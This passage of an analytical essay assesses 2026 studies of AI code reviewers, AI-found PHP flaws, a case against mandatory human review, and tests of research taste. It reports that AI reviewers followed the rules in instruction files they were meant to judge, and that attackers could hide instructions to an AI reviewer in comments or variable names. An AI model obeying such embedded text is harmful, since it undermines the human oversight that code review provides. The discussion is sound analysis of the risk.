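Low effort also explains part of the result. About a third of Codex's reviews were one-sentence dismissals that did not address the instructions, which is probably why it came last. The other two products wrote proper reviews and still recovered less than 4%. But each product had only one attempt, and 105 of the 132 recovered concerns were found by only one of the three. If all three were unable to find the same concerns and could find all the others, their findings would overlap much more, so further attempts would probably recover more of the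 human concerns.

Stronger AI models have appeared since, but they may not be much better at this kind of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, based partly on other users' reactions, but it concerns an ability that a reviewer needs.

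One of the study's findings fits the word "structural" well. Coding agents automatically load a project's instruction file and follow it. When a product reviewed a change to this file, it treated the new text as its own instructions, and in several cases followed the rules it was supposed to judge. Developers could prevent this by having the AI reviewer read the file as ordinary text. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the gap reflects a fundamental limit or a task that AI companies have neglected in training. Their results show that three products could not replace human reviewers of these files in 2026, but are at least as consistent with neglect as with a fundamental limit.

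### Ordinary code and the PHP flaws

AI reviewers do much better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite c-CRAB, a benchmark on which single tools recover 20% to 32% of the known problems and four tools together recover 41.5%. On another, Code Review Bench, the strongest tool scores 73% to 77%. These benchmarks use different changes and different rules for counting a match, so their scores can't be used to calculate how much harder instruction files are to review. But they do show that the same kind of product that recovers a few percent of the concerns about instructions can review ordinary code.

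Recall, the share of known problems that a reviewer finds, also doesn't account for false alarms. An AI reviewer that flagged every line would have perfect recall and be useless. On a third benchmark, CR-Bench, tools with high recall have a precision of about 5%, so roughly 19 of every 20 comments do not correspond to a real problem. Developers who have to read them all may soon start ignoring the tool's comments, including the correct ones.

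Security researchers have had success with AI models where they can test each suspicion. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did. According to *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026), OpenAI said the firm Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the two. Experts quoted in that article emphasised that people still had to guide the work and judge the results.

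PHP's source code is public, so any programmer could have looked for these flaws, and the human reviewers who accepted the code had missed them. The discovery is therefore good evidence that AI-assisted audits can find serious faults that human reviewers miss. It is weaker evidence about context, because a security researcher can check a suspected flaw by attempting an attack, and nobody needs to know anything about a particular website to agree that strangers shouldn't be able to take it over. An AI reviewer that runs the refund routine, however, can recognise the wrong result only if it knows the card rule.

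### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (June 2026) argues that AI agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary. He takes four purposes of code review from Bacchelli and Bird (finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team informed) and says that AI agents can serve each of them faster and more cheaply. An AI agent can read the whole project, its tests, its documentation and the history of every function, whereas a person usually reads only the changed lines. It can also repair a fault and rerun the tests at any hour.

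His second argument is that the common practice of having a person approve code written by an AI agent gives only an illusion of safety. AI-written code looks plausible, the tests pass, and thorough reading takes too much effort, so the reviewer approves it. As agents produce more code, the queue grows and each change gets less attention. He would rather have a second, independent AI agent review the code, and call in a person only if that agent is uncertain or the change is particularly risky.

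The third argument is about time. Developers at large firms spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for a response. That time was justified when reviewers caught faults that nothing else did. As AI reviewers improve, fewer faults remain for people to catch, but reviewing takes them just as long.

His low opinion of human review has support, since people often overlook even faults they would recognise. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research by Yu and others in which individual reviewers approved more AI-written changes over time and commented on fewer. His evidence for AI reviewers is weaker. He presents no new data, and the studies he cites on the quality of AI review comments date from 2022 and 2023. They tested models far less capable than today's, so they can't establish or refute his claim about current products. He also relies on SWE-bench,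 whose tests accept many patches that maintainers would reject.

He responds to five objections. The first is that an AI reviewer may silently approve something it doesn't understand. He suggests requiring several AI models to agree and training them to admit uncertainty. The second is that an AI model may overlook the same security mistakes it tends to make when writing code, so he recommends specialised AI reviewers. Both remedies help when one model misses something that another would notice, but not when all of them lack the same fact. For example, five AI reviewers that have never come across the card rule may all approve the refund routine.

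Monperrus has no full answer to the third objection, that an attacker could hide instructions to the AI reviewer in a comment or a variable name. He calls this a new kind of attack that does not exist for human reviewers. The instruction-file study shows that the problem can arise without an attacker, because products followed text that ordinary contributors had written in good faith.

The last two objections are that only people can judge whether a change suits the system's architecture and take responsibility for its effects on users. Monperrus replies that reviews of individual changes were never the right place for either, because architecture belongs in design documents and separate reviews, and ethical questions belong in planning and in monitoring after release. This division is reasonable, but it assumes that the planners thought of everything. In the refund example they missed something,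 and the reviewer was the last person who could have noticed.

Monperrus's account of knowledge transfer has a similar weakness. AI agents can explain a change to anyone who asks, probably better than a busy colleague, but a team learns from an explanation only if somebody reads it. Some practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues worry about "cognitive debt", which builds up when developers no longer gain the understanding that review used to require. Monperrus accepts that teams may lose informal conversations and recommends mentoring and pair programming. If teams don't replace those conversations, fewer people will be able to answer an AI reviewer's questions about anything that isn't on record.

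The dispute is narrower than his title suggests. He still wants people to review decisions with lasting consequences for the architecture, code that protects the security of regulated systems, and any change whose correctness depends on a requirement the AI agents have never seen. The refund routine falls under this last exception, as does much of what defenders of human review care about.

Such a change is hard to recognise because the new refund routine looks like an ordinary bug fix. A human reviewer helps only if the firm picks one who knows the card rule. An AI reviewer might do better by asking whether the firm limits what may go back to the card and to the voucher. Yang and colleagues propose something similar for instruction files. Their AI reviewer would correct simple mistakes itself, gather the relevant history for the hard questions, and then interview a maintainer. People would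 then spend their time answering questions instead of reading code, and the result would depend on whether the AI reviewer asked good questions.

### Two tests of research judgement

Researchers also have to make judgements that nobody has formalised, such as which project is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

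The highest-scoring AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

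As in the instruction-file study, the standard here is human opinion, but Baig and colleagues did estimate how well a second person would meet it. People are far from unanimous even on pairs chosen for agreement, and their estimated agreement before discussion was 53%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the AI models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so we don't know whether those the researchers preferred would have led to better research.

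In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoided this problem by measuring results. They set eight machine-learning tasks, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The AI model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the researchers compared the model with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score.

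So an AI model can outdo experts at a skill that nobody has reduced to rules. But the skill is narrower than the one in TASTE, because the researchers chose the problems and every task came with a quick and reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method from the AI models in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 dropped from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and an older model fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had known the scoring method, so the lower figures understate how well the AI models would compare with people working without it.
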